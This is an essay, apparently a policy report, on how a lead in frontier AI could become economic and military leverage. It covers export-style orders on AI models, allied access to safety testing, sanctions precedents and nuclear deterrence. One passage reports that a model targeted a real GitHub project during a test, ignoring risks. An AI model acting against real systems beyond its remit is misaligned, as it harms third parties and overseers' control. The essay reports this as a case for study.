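Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. The company promised the American government early access to important new models, prompt warnings about failed safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this extended work already under way, so it is unclear how much of it was a condition for lifting the order.

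The Commerce Department didn't ask other governments for anything, so the episode is better evidence of the American government's power over its own companies than of its power over other states. It was also only a mild test of dependence, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and customers who lost it could go back to the model they had used the week before. A ban on systems that ran a country's hospitals and banks would do far more harm, and so might also meet far more resistance. We can't estimate either effect from 19 days without two new models.

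The episode shows how quickly the American government can act. Kessler said there was no interagency review, because this kind of letter doesn't require one. The State Department, which manages relations with allies, therefore had no formal say.

### How allies and companies reacted

The European Union negotiated for weeks to get Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The ban reportedly also applied to Britain's AI Security Institute and to the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*. The European Commission objected that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Britain's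 Cabinet Office later ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the best models, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, citing the Financial Times.

More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the order, Computer Weekly reports. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners, but it objected that this kind of process kept the best tools from "global partners who need them", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). For the last days of June, almost no foreign customer could use the newest model from either company.

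Chatham House, a British think tank, criticised both the order and the way the government reversed it. It argued that unpredictable decisions confuse investors, that restrictions won't fully stop a valuable technology from spreading, and that blocking a release doesn't slow work on the next model. It also thought shutting out allied safety institutes would leave the United States with less evidence and fewer trusted partners in a shared emergency, such as a financial crash caused by AI. Kimi K2.7's performance supports the point about spread. But a short delay can still help if it lets defenders repair their systems before attackers get the same tools.

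### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested all of Anthropic's earlier major models. Similar American organisations did get access, according to a Financial Times report described in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, quotes the company as saying that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to include more partners at home and abroad. Anthropic declined to explain why it had left out the British institute. Days later, it gave the EU's cybersecurity agency the older Mythos 5, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

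A likely explanation emerged on 25 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites an American official who said the government wanted to secure US systems first, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. The institute had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, perhaps because American testers had already finished their own tests.

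Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that British officials played down the news in public. Some had privately told the Financial Times that they feared losing access to the most advanced models for good. A government trying to change a supplier's mind has good reason to avoid a public quarrel, so mild statements are poor evidence that it feels secure.

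The White House then dropped its request, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that American companies could again share models with the institute before release. The institute has since published a joint review with Anthropic of an attack that the older Mythos 5 attempted on a real software project (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). In December it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest simulated cyberattack in just over five hours (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). But Britain still has no right to see any model. The companies share them voluntarily, and the White House could repeat its request.

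### How dependence becomes leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in his classic *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a country gains influence over another by being able to stop trading with it. This influence grows with the harm the other country would suffer and the difficulty it would have finding a new partner. One of his main examples was Nazi Germany, which bought so much from its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe that losing its business would have hurt them badly.

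The harm from losing access to rented AI depends on how much work the system does and whether anyone else can still do it. An insurer in Leeds that uses AI to help its staff write letters would work more slowly without it, but if it had dismissed its claims handlers two years earlier, it would be unable to process claims. It couldn't quickly replace the handlers, because some will have taken other jobs and new ones need training.

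How quickly the insurer can switch models depends partly on how it built its systems. If they can send the same work to several models, the switch might take a day. Otherwise the insurer may have to rewrite software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients in June to check their promises to customers, their data rules and any regulations for their industry before moving work to another model, even when one is available.

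Suppose an economy produces £250 billion a month, about as much as Britain's. If a ban does no lasting damage, it costs that economy the monthly fall in output multiplied by the number of months it takes to replace the service.

| Fall in output during the ban | Months to replace the service | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | £0.25 billion |
| 10% | 1 | £25 billion |
| 10% | 12 | £300 billion |
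| 40% | 12 | £1,200 billion |

The first row is probably closest to today's situation. Under full labour automation, a country could end up in the last row or in a worse position. The second and third rows differ only in how long it takes to find a substitute, and that difference makes the loss twelve times as large.

In principle, a country threatened with a ban should accept any demand that would cost it less than the ban, provided it believes the threat. Suppose American companies earn £5 billion a month there. A year's ban would cost them £60 billion, and some customers might never come back. If the United States wanted a concession worth £10 billion, carrying out the threat would cost six times what the concession was worth, so the other government might refuse and wait.

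A threat to cut others off is more believable if the people who make it don't bear the cost. In June Anthropic lost the sales, while the Commerce Department lost nothing comparable. A government might also accept a loss in one country to frighten others. But AI companies can lobby against a ban that hurts them, and they will fight harder as their foreign business grows.

Withholding only the newest model costs the supplier much less than a complete ban, because foreign customers keep paying for the older ones. The harm to those customers depends on how fast AI is improving. They might barely notice a six-month delay at today's pace, but the same delay could leave them unable to compete if progress sped up.

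Cutting off a single country may also become easier. In June Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans, so the order hurt American customers as well. Anthropic provides Mythos 5.1 only to organisations it has vetted, so it could drop those in one country without affecting the rest.

### Payments and chips

Governments have cut other countries off before, with mixed results. In 2012 SWIFT, the Belgian company whose network carries payment messages between banks, disconnected many Iranian banks to comply with EU sanctions. Together with an oil embargo, this cost Iran much of its export income, and in 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Russia was better prepared when Visa and Mastercard left in 2022. Russians could still use their cards at home because the government had built its own payment network after American sanctions disrupted some cards in 2014.

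American controls on chips affected two Chinese companies differently. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned sales of American parts to the telecoms company ZTE, which had broken sanctions rules. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks, and by June it had agreed to pay a $1 billion fine and replace its board. Huawei faced tightening restrictions from 2019, and its revenue fell by almost 30% in 2021. But it had the money and engineers to develop replacements, and in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced chip made in China.

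A ban on rented AI would take effect faster than a ban on chips. Huawei could stockpile chips before the controls tightened, and those chips kept working. Access to a rented model, like access to a payment network, ends as soon as the supplier closes the account. A country could still use AI if it had downloaded an open-weight model and owned the hardware to run it.

The broader record suggests that economic pressure fails more often than it works. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues examined about 200 cases of sanctions since the First World War and judged roughly a third at least partly successful, rising to about half when the demand was modest. The political scientist Robert Pape argued that these figures were far too high. Both assessments may understate the power of threats, because a government that gives in before sanctions are imposed isn't counted. Few of the countries in those cases depended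 on one supplier for anything as important as most of their labour.

### What a leader could ask for

Small demands would be the easiest to enforce. Britain's digital services tax raises roughly £1 billion a year, so a government that faced a loss of £25 billion for keeping it would have a strong reason to abolish it. The United States could also demand that other countries cut tariffs on its goods, drop fines against its technology companies or weaken their rules on AI.

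The leading country could also ask for military bases, or for minerals such as lithium and copper. Ukraine offers a partial precedent. In March 2025 the United States suspended weapons deliveries and intelligence sharing for about a week, then resumed both after Ukraine accepted its proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. The following month, Ukraine signed an agreement that gave the United States a share in future mineral projects. Ukraine was unusually vulnerable because it was fighting a war and depended on American intelligence to survive.

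If the United States made access to its AI conditional on a ban on Chinese models and chips, a country that agreed would lose its best alternative and find every later threat harder to resist. Washington might also have security reasons for the ban, so its allies could find it hard to tell whether the aim was protection or control.

A country that gives in once is still dependent. Its government might abolish a tax this year, accept a military base the next and sign over a mine the year after, because each concession seemed less harmful than losing access. Together, the concessions could amount to more than it would have agreed to at the start.

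### Would a country without its own AI still be sovereign?

Leicht argues that countries without frontier AI will eventually stop being sovereign in any meaningful sense. As the leading country pulled ahead, they would have too little economic leverage to refuse if it wanted their land, resources or military bases.

Leicht is talking about practical freedom, since a country that rents AI would keep its laws, borders and seat at the United Nations. All countries depend on others for something. Britain's nuclear submarines carry missiles from a stock that the United States maintains, yet few people would say Britain is not sovereign. Governments also resist some demands even when resisting could hurt them. In January 2026 Denmark refused to give up Greenland, although President Trump threatened tariffs and Denmark relied on American protection. Leicht's claim is convincing only if a ban would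 do so much damage that a government could not survive it politically, as in the last row of the table.

Competition among American AI companies offers other countries limited protection, because all of the companies are subject to the same government. In June a customer who lost Fable 5 could turn to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the Commerce Department could have written to OpenAI as well. Only a seller outside the US government's control can limit what that government demands, and for now that mostly means a Chinese one. A country that could buy from both the United States and China would get better terms from each, although China might make demands of its own.

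Open-weight models limit the damage a cutoff can do. A country that has downloaded one and has enough chips can fall back on a system about half a year behind the best. Today that lag would be an inconvenience for most firms. The protection would shrink if AI began to improve much faster. Most countries also don't have enough chips to move all their work to their own machines. The United States could refuse to sell them more, though it couldn't take back the chips they already own.

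The leader would also have a lot to lose. American AI companies depend on chip suppliers in Europe and Asia, and they are building data centres in countries such as Norway and the United Arab Emirates. In 2025, China put this kind of pressure on the United States by restricting exports of rare earth metals, which carmakers need for motors. Some factories had to stop work, and the US government later lifted new restrictions on chip-design software as part of a deal to resume the exports.

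This protection would fade if the leading country's own robots could make the chips and the machines that make the chips. Cutting off foreign customers would then cost it little more than the fees they pay. It would have less reason to want other countries' goods, but might still want their land and minerals.

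## Would the leading country gain military dominance?

A leading country that wanted another country's land or minerals could also try to take them by force. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. The more than 180 others would have to resist with conventional forces or call on an ally. For many of them, the strongest ally is the United States, which is also the country most likely to take the lead.

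### Countries without nuclear weapons

Better technology can already decide a war quickly. In 1991 an American-led coalition defeated Iraq, which had one of the world's largest armies, after about six weeks of bombing and 100 hours of ground fighting. Iraq had thousands of tanks, but the coalition could often find and hit them before they were close enough to fire back.

Superintelligence could give the country that has it a much larger advantage. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine that only one country has AGI. That country has millions of automated researchers working on its missiles, flies millions of drones as skilfully as an ace fighter pilot, and attacks its enemies' computer networks on a scale no human staff could match. They suggest that it might win a conventional war against all other countries at once. This is a thought experiment, and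 they do not model an actual war.

Part of the advantage would come from cheaper weapons. Govind Pimpale, who works at an American think tank, predicts in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. He bases this partly on the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending, and finance, legal work, sales and administration take another 21–22%. AI could do most of that work. The remaining 31–51% pays for production, which includes engineers' time as well as welding and materials. He gives the example of a star tracker, the device a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, which can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. The maker sells so few that each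 buyer pays a large share of the design and testing.

The same accounts show how hard a tenfold reduction would be. Suppose a missile costs $1 million, of which $400,000 pays for research, $200,000 for administration and $400,000 for production. Even if AI did all the research and administration for nothing, the missile would still cost $400,000. Reaching $100,000 would also require cutting production costs by three quarters. Robots might make that possible, but Pimpale doesn't assume any progress in robotics in his forecast. He expects larger savings on weapons than on commercial rockets, because military contractors do more paperwork and have to hire from a small pool of people with security clearance. Automated office work could plausibly make such weapons two or three times cheaper, but a tenfold fall probably requires automated factories too.

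### Cyber operations

AI has changed cyber operations sooner than other kinds of warfare because cyberattacks don't require factories. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of tasks that leading models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In February 2026, the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of every eight months three months earlier. Two models released that spring exceeded the faster trend.

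According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated network in December that had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and whose designers had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6 Astra also broke in, and both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Jakarta Post reports that the designers spent five months building the test and that a model solved it the first time they used it.

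The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were trying to stop the models. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't show a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought the simulated network might be better protected than many real ones. Attackers using AI have recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

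Defenders can use AI too, and nobody knows which side will benefit more. A country that the leader had shut out of its AI would probably fare worse, because it would have to protect its power stations and ports with older models than the attacker's. The leader might then be able to stop that country's trains or payments without sending troops.

### From a design to an army

A better weapon design is of little military use until a country has built the weapon in large numbers and its forces know how to fight with it. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001. The aircraft first flew in 2006, and the US Marines declared their first squadron ready for combat in 2015. AI could shorten the design work and write much of the software, but the country would still have to run the engines for thousands of hours, find out what breaks in heat or dust, and equip the factories.

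Simpler weapons take much less time to build. Ukraine made more than a million small drones in 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion, without any lead in AI. This suggests that a leading country could quickly arm itself with cheap autonomous weapons, but also that a weaker country could build many of them to defend itself.

Materials could also hold the leader back. China refines most of the world's rare earth metals, which are used in missiles and fighter jets, and makes many of the parts for small drones. Even with a lead in AI models, the United States would still depend on China for these supplies until American companies had built their own mines, refineries and factories.

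Armed forces also have to change how they fight. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), reports former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig's view that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compared a military that can't absorb it to someone facing a feast with his jaw wired shut. Self-flying drones would need no pilots, so training would take less time. But commanders would still have to learn when to trust the drones, which an enemy would be trying to deceive.

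A six-month lead at today's pace is unlikely to give any country an army that nobody can resist, since most weapons take longer than that to build. A lead of several years might be enough, or a shorter one if the leader's robots could build more robots and weapons factories. Most countries without nuclear weapons would then have little chance of winning a conventional war against the leader.

### How nuclear weapons protect a weaker country

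A country with nuclear weapons can deter an attack it could not defeat, but only if it has a second-strike capability, meaning it can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. If some of its weapons are sure to survive, even a much richer or better-armed attacker gains nothing from striking first.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours in November 2025 that a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on who is stronger than on who cares more about the outcome and will run a greater risk of nuclear war. For example, the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power, yet they have rarely been able to make it do anything it strongly opposes. Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect AI to bring large advantages, but not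 complete domination as long as rivals can still strike back with nuclear weapons after being attacked.

Nuclear weapons protect a country's own territory much better than its interests elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib point out that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody believed the United States would risk its cities over it. If China led in AI, they argue, the United States could still deter an invasion of its territory but perhaps not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. If the United States led instead, China and Russia might similarly be safe at home while American-equipped forces won wars on their borders.

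Governments may also disagree about which attacks would justify a nuclear response. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that India attacked infrastructure linked to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 conflict. Indian officers denied hitting one suspected storage site. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, but another government might have, and a leading country that relied on such restraint would be taking a serious risk.

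### The case that a large lead could undo deterrence

Pimpale argues that a disarming attack is physically possible but has been too expensive. The attacker would have to destroy the other side's submarines, mobile launchers and fixed silos almost at once, and keep the other side from firing when it saw the attack coming. The attacker would also have to intercept any surviving missiles, and its leaders would have to overcome the strong moral taboo against using nuclear weapons.

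His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defending country spends ten dollars for every dollar its rival spends. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and a missile still cost $1 million, the defending country would spend ten cents for every dollar its rival spends. The table shows what happens if the rival builds 1,000 more missiles for $1 billion and each interceptor stops one missile.

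| Cost of an interceptor | Leader's cost of stopping 1,000 missiles |
|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 billion |
| $1 million | $1 billion |
| $100,000 | $0.1 billion |

In the last row, the rival can't restore its deterrent by building more missiles, because the leader can counter each one for a tenth of its price. Pimpale expects a similar cost reversal for the satellites and underwater drones that would search for launchers and submarines. The leader could build all of these systems at the same time. More accurate weapons could also have smaller warheads, so an attack might kill tens of thousands of people rather than the millions an older plan would have killed. He fears this would weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

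He sees few good options for the rival. It could keep its forces on higher alert, but that would make an accidental war more likely. It could try to slow the leader's AI development before the lead became too large. It could also propose a treaty, but the leader would have little reason to sign one that only helped the rival.

The example assumes that costs fall a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, whereas Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper. A tenfold reduction leads to the middle row, where missile and interceptor cost the same. The leader would then win the race only if it could outspend its rival, which it probably could if its economy had grown much larger.

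One interceptor per missile is also far too few. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably stop a single North Korean missile, because most of them would be over the wrong part of the world at the moment of launch. At $100,000 each, they would cost $160 million, more than three times as much as the missile even if it cost $50 million. A faster missile would require many more interceptors.

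Money may not be the main obstacle. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. At Pimpale's original ratio, where countering new missiles costs ten times as much as building them, the United States would need to spend about 0.7% of its output for every 1% of output Russia spent on missiles. If cost were all that protected Russia's arsenal, the arsenal should already be in serious danger.

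### The case that deterrence would survive

Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal, disable the systems leaders use to order a launch, or block the missiles in flight. They think AI could help with each, but that all three would remain extremely difficult.

To destroy the arsenal, the attacker would have to know where every weapon was. AI could combine data from many sensors and find patterns that human analysts miss, but the oceans are vast and noisy. Submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines quite well, but never well enough to attempt a disarming strike. On land, Russia and China can move missiles on trucks, hide them in tunnels or under nets, and build decoys. These methods don't require advanced AI, so a country far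 behind in technology could still protect its launchers.

The purpose of attacking the command system would be to prevent anyone from ordering retaliation. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct nuclear hit, and governments have several separate ways to send orders. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system for retaliating if the leadership is dead. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed.

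Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference here, and the hardest to assess. A successful attack might delay a response long enough for the attacker to find more launchers. But the attacker couldn't test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and the other side might interpret an intrusion as the start of a war. The British test results from December 2026, a year after the interview, make the danger from cyberattack look greater. But they provide little evidence about nuclear command systems, which are among the best-protected networks in the world and are partly non-digital.

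Missile defence has to work in less than half an hour against objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, some of which may be decoys. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but the other side would do all it could to keep the training data secret or misleading. Winter-Levy said that American officials were discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. If AI made the system ten times cheaper, the United States could easily afford it, but Russia could still overwhelm it or use weapons that don't arrive by missile, such as the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing.

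The attacker would also need to be almost certain of success before it began. Suppose its chance of destroying each launcher is independent of what happens to the others. The table shows its chance of destroying all of them if the chance for each one is 99% or 99.9%.

| Number of launchers | 99% chance for each | 99.9% chance for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
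| 300 | 5% | 74% |

The attempts would not be independent. A sensor that could find one hidden launcher could probably find others, which would raise the chance of total success, but a disguise that hid one launcher from it might also hide the rest. The attacker also could not know its chances, because nobody can rehearse destroying another country's entire arsenal. Lalwani doubts that a president would risk such an attack based on an AI system's assurance that it had found all of China's weapons.

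A strike that destroyed nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons could still be catastrophic for the country that launched it. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026) concludes that if a strike destroyed 95% of Russia's or China's arsenal, the remaining 5% could still do unacceptable damage. China has about 600 warheads, so 30 would survive. But some strategists, and the US government in its long-standing policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. On that view, AI could matter a lot even if it never made a perfect strike possible, because a president who expected to lose fewer cities could make more believable threats.

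AI might even make weapons easier to hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI could become a "fog of war machine". The Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that swarms of underwater drones could imitate a missile submarine, and that false images could mislead an enemy watching by satellite. A country whose AI is six months behind the leader's could probably do much of this, but one with no good AI would have to rely on nets, tunnels and dummy trucks.

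Governments that fear for their arsenals may defend them by building more warheads, driving their launchers faster or letting junior commanders order a launch, all of which make accidents more likely. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, New START, expired in February 2026. Kimball writes that the United States, Russia and China are all strengthening their arsenals and adding AI to their command systems, which could leave leaders with less time to think in a crisis. Deterrence could therefore survive a large AI lead but become more likely to fail by mistake.

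### If progress were very fast

Lalwani and Winter-Levy make an exception for AI going from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months. They say the outcome then depends on whether the leader can turn progress in AI into military advantage faster than its rivals can protect their weapons. If it can, those weapons may be vulnerable for a time.

In an OpenAI paper, Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, so the following decade brings a century's worth of progress. By then, the US Navy would not yet have sent the last of its 12 planned Columbia-class submarines on its first patrol. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. At ten times the usual speed, 20 years of progress would take two years. Pruet and colleagues present their scenario as an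 illustration and acknowledge that there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science.

Rivals would have some warning if the leader had to build something large. The White House estimated that Golden Dome, its planned missile defence system, would take three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls generous. A rival could use that time to build more missiles. Rivals would see nothing, however, if the United States only improved the software that analyses images and signals its satellites already collect. In 1949 American aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by catching radioactive dust on paper filters. The Modern War Institute doubts that the arrival of superintelligence will leave any equivalent sign.

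The leader could benefit without attacking. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan raises the danger that rivals might lose confidence in their ability to retaliate if they came to believe that the United States could reliably find their submarines. A government that lost this confidence might back down from a dispute it would once have risked, or become more likely to fire first in a crisis.

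Even in this case, Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect politics and institutions to slow the leader down. Its armed forces would have to test the new capability and build it into their plans, and a president would have to decide to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons based on a discovery a few months old. This is a good reason to doubt that the leader would attack quickly. But these delays would protect rivals less if AI systems had by then taken over most of the testing and planning, or if the rivals were even slower to react.

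### Russia, China, Britain and India

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated the size of each country's arsenal in January 2025. The last column shows how many warheads would be left after a strike that destroyed 95% of them.

| Country | Warheads | How it launches them | 5% of warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | Submarines, trucks, silos, aircraft | 215 |
| China | 600 | Submarines, trucks, silos, aircraft | 30 |
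| Britain | 225 | Submarines | 11 |
| India | 180 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, a few submarines | 9 |

Russia has by far the largest and most varied of these arsenals, and therefore the hardest to destroy, but it can barely compete in AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* therefore predicts that Russia's position will weaken unless another country, such as China, supplies it with chips and models. Its oil and conventional forces would matter less and less, until nuclear threats were almost its only source of leverage. Such threats work poorly in ordinary disputes because few people would believe that Russia would start a nuclear war over a trade agreement.

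China has far fewer warheads but a much better chance of keeping its deterrent. Its AI is about half a year behind the American frontier, and its factories could produce launchers, decoys and drones in large numbers. According to the essay, the United States probably could not undo China's deterrent even if it reached AGI first. Uncertainty about a first strike would give China time to strengthen its forces, which would in turn give it more time. Pimpale's argument applies to China only if the American lead grows much larger.

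The percentages in the table are misleading for Britain. It has four missile submarines, and at least one has been on patrol at all times since 1969. Under limits the government announced in 2010, each carried up to 40 warheads. An enemy that destroyed the base and the other boats could still face about 40 warheads from the one at sea, unless it found that boat too. Britain's deterrent may therefore depend on whether a single submarine stays hidden, which is the case in the first row of the launcher table. The government could reduce that risk by keeping more boats at sea, but it would need more submarines and crews.

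Britain also depends on the United States for its submarines' missiles. It builds its own warheads, and only the prime minister can authorise their use, so an American president can't veto a launch. But the missiles come from a shared stock that the US Navy maintains in Georgia, and without American help the force would gradually become unusable. The submarines can help protect Britain from Russia, or from China if China became the leading country, as long as the American alliance lasts. If the United States became the leading country, it could threaten to withhold missile maintenance as well as AI, so the submarines give Britain no lasting independence from it.

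India doesn't depend on another country in this way, but its missiles have a shorter reach. Its longest-range missile, Agni-V, can travel more than 5,000 kilometres, far enough to hit Chinese cities but less than half the distance to New York. India built its arsenal to deter China and Pakistan. If China became the leader, it might learn to find India's few submarines and intercept some Indian missiles. India could respond cheaply by building more mobile launchers and decoys.

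If the United States were the leading country, it would have little reason to attack India, but India could not deter an attack by threatening to retaliate against American cities. The greater danger to India may be that the United States would share its technology with India's rivals. The Modern War Institute asks how stable the Korean peninsula would be if South Korea obtained AI good enough to track North Korea's weapons. The same question would arise if India or Pakistan could find the other's launchers.

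### Would a country use such an advantage?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In August 1945 it used two against Japan, which could not retaliate. It did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly, although the two countries soon became enemies.

Winter-Levy gives moral and political reasons for this restraint. American leaders thought the public would not accept an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they didn't want another war or the reputation of an aggressor. But the United States also had few bombs, nine in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, and the Soviet army could have invaded much of Western Europe in response. American leaders also thought they had more time, since the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. So the episode is only weak evidence about what a government would do if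 it expected to win with few losses and knew its lead might end within months.

The atomic monopoly also did little to make other countries obey the United States. Communists took control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. The United States moved bombers to Britain as a warning but broke the blockade by flying in food and coal. Stalin could reasonably doubt that the United States would destroy Moscow over Berlin. A country with superintelligence could make smaller and more believable threats, for example to switch off a power grid or disable a navy in port. It might therefore get more from its advantage than the United States got from the atomic bomb.

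Military superiority doesn't guarantee political control. Winter-Levy cites the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States had far better weapons than its opponents but could not impose the government it wanted. Part of the reason was that American voters grew tired of the spending and the deaths, which in Vietnam included more than 58,000 Americans. With full labour automation, a leading country could use machines as soldiers, police and translators and keep them in place for decades. People under occupation might resist as hard as before, but voters in the leading country would have much less reason to demand that it end.

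## Would rivals act before the lead became decisive?

China or Russia might try to stop the leading country while they still could. A government that expects to be much weaker in five years may prefer a confrontation now, even if the leading country has no plans to attack it and promises to treat it well.

### A promise nobody can enforce

War destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful deal would usually leave both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that one reason governments that understand this still fight is the commitment problem. No court or police force can make a powerful state keep its word, so a rising state can't bind itself to be generous later. A declining state may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

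Suppose the country leading in AI and a rival both want something worth 100, such as control of a region's minerals, and can only divide it some years from now. If they fought today, the rival would have an even chance of winning everything. By the time they can divide it, the leader's AI will have cut that chance to 10%. Each side would lose 15 from the fighting itself, whenever it happened.

Fighting now is worth 35 to the rival (half of 100, minus 15). If the rival waits, the leader could expect 75 from a later war (90 minus 15), so the leader would concede at most 25. The rival therefore fights. Both would do better with a split of 40 for the rival and 60 for the leader, since war now is worth 35 to each. But the rival has no reason to believe a promise of 40, because the leader would gain by breaking it once strong.

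The table shows how the rival's choice depends on the cost of war.

| Cost of war to each side | Value to the rival of fighting now | What the leader might concede later | Does the rival gain by fighting now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 35 | 0 to 25 | Yes |
| 40 | 10 | 0 to 50 | Only if it expects a concession below 10 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 to 60 | No |
| 1,000 | −950 | 0 to 100 | No |

The leader might concede nothing, because by then a war would cost the rival more than its 10% chance of winning was worth. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands, and the rival must accept them or fight. If war costs 40, such a leader would offer 0, and the rival would still do better to fight now. A more generous leader might offer up to 50, and then the rival would do better to wait. The rival has no incentive to fight now, regardless of what the leader would offer, only if war costs 50 or more.

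The rival is certain to fight if waiting would reduce its expected winnings by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. In the first row, waiting would reduce its winnings by 40, and the combined losses from war would be 30. Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, underlies all three kinds of commitment problem that Fearon describes.

Fearon writes that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. German leaders risked war in 1914 partly because Russia was growing stronger and could soon have pressed harder against Germany's ally Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. Even if Russia had promised restraint, nobody could have held it to the promise ten years later. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself. China might similarly worry less about an American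 invasion than about having to accept American terms on Taiwan.

A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving away part of its new strength. At a war cost of 40, the leader could make waiting the rival's better choice by immediately giving it something worth more than 10, such as advanced chips or a copy of the leader's best model. But a transfer that made the rival safer would also shorten the lead.

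Fearon's other explanation for war is that governments hide how strong they are. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were confident of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence, but revealing its plans would have made them less effective. A government with a new AI cyberweapon would have the same problem, because showing a rival how the weapon could disable its radar would help the rival fix the weakness. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that secrecy and especially the commitment problem create a significant risk of war before any country has superintelligence.

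### Between nuclear powers

The losses from a nuclear war would far exceed the value of almost anything two governments could be fighting over, as in the last row of the table. China would therefore have little reason to start an open war with the United States, even if it expected to decline sharply.

Nuclear weapons also make waiting less dangerous, because they would still protect the weaker country's own territory. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon concludes that being first to AGI is therefore unlikely to bring a military advantage large enough to justify a preemptive attack.

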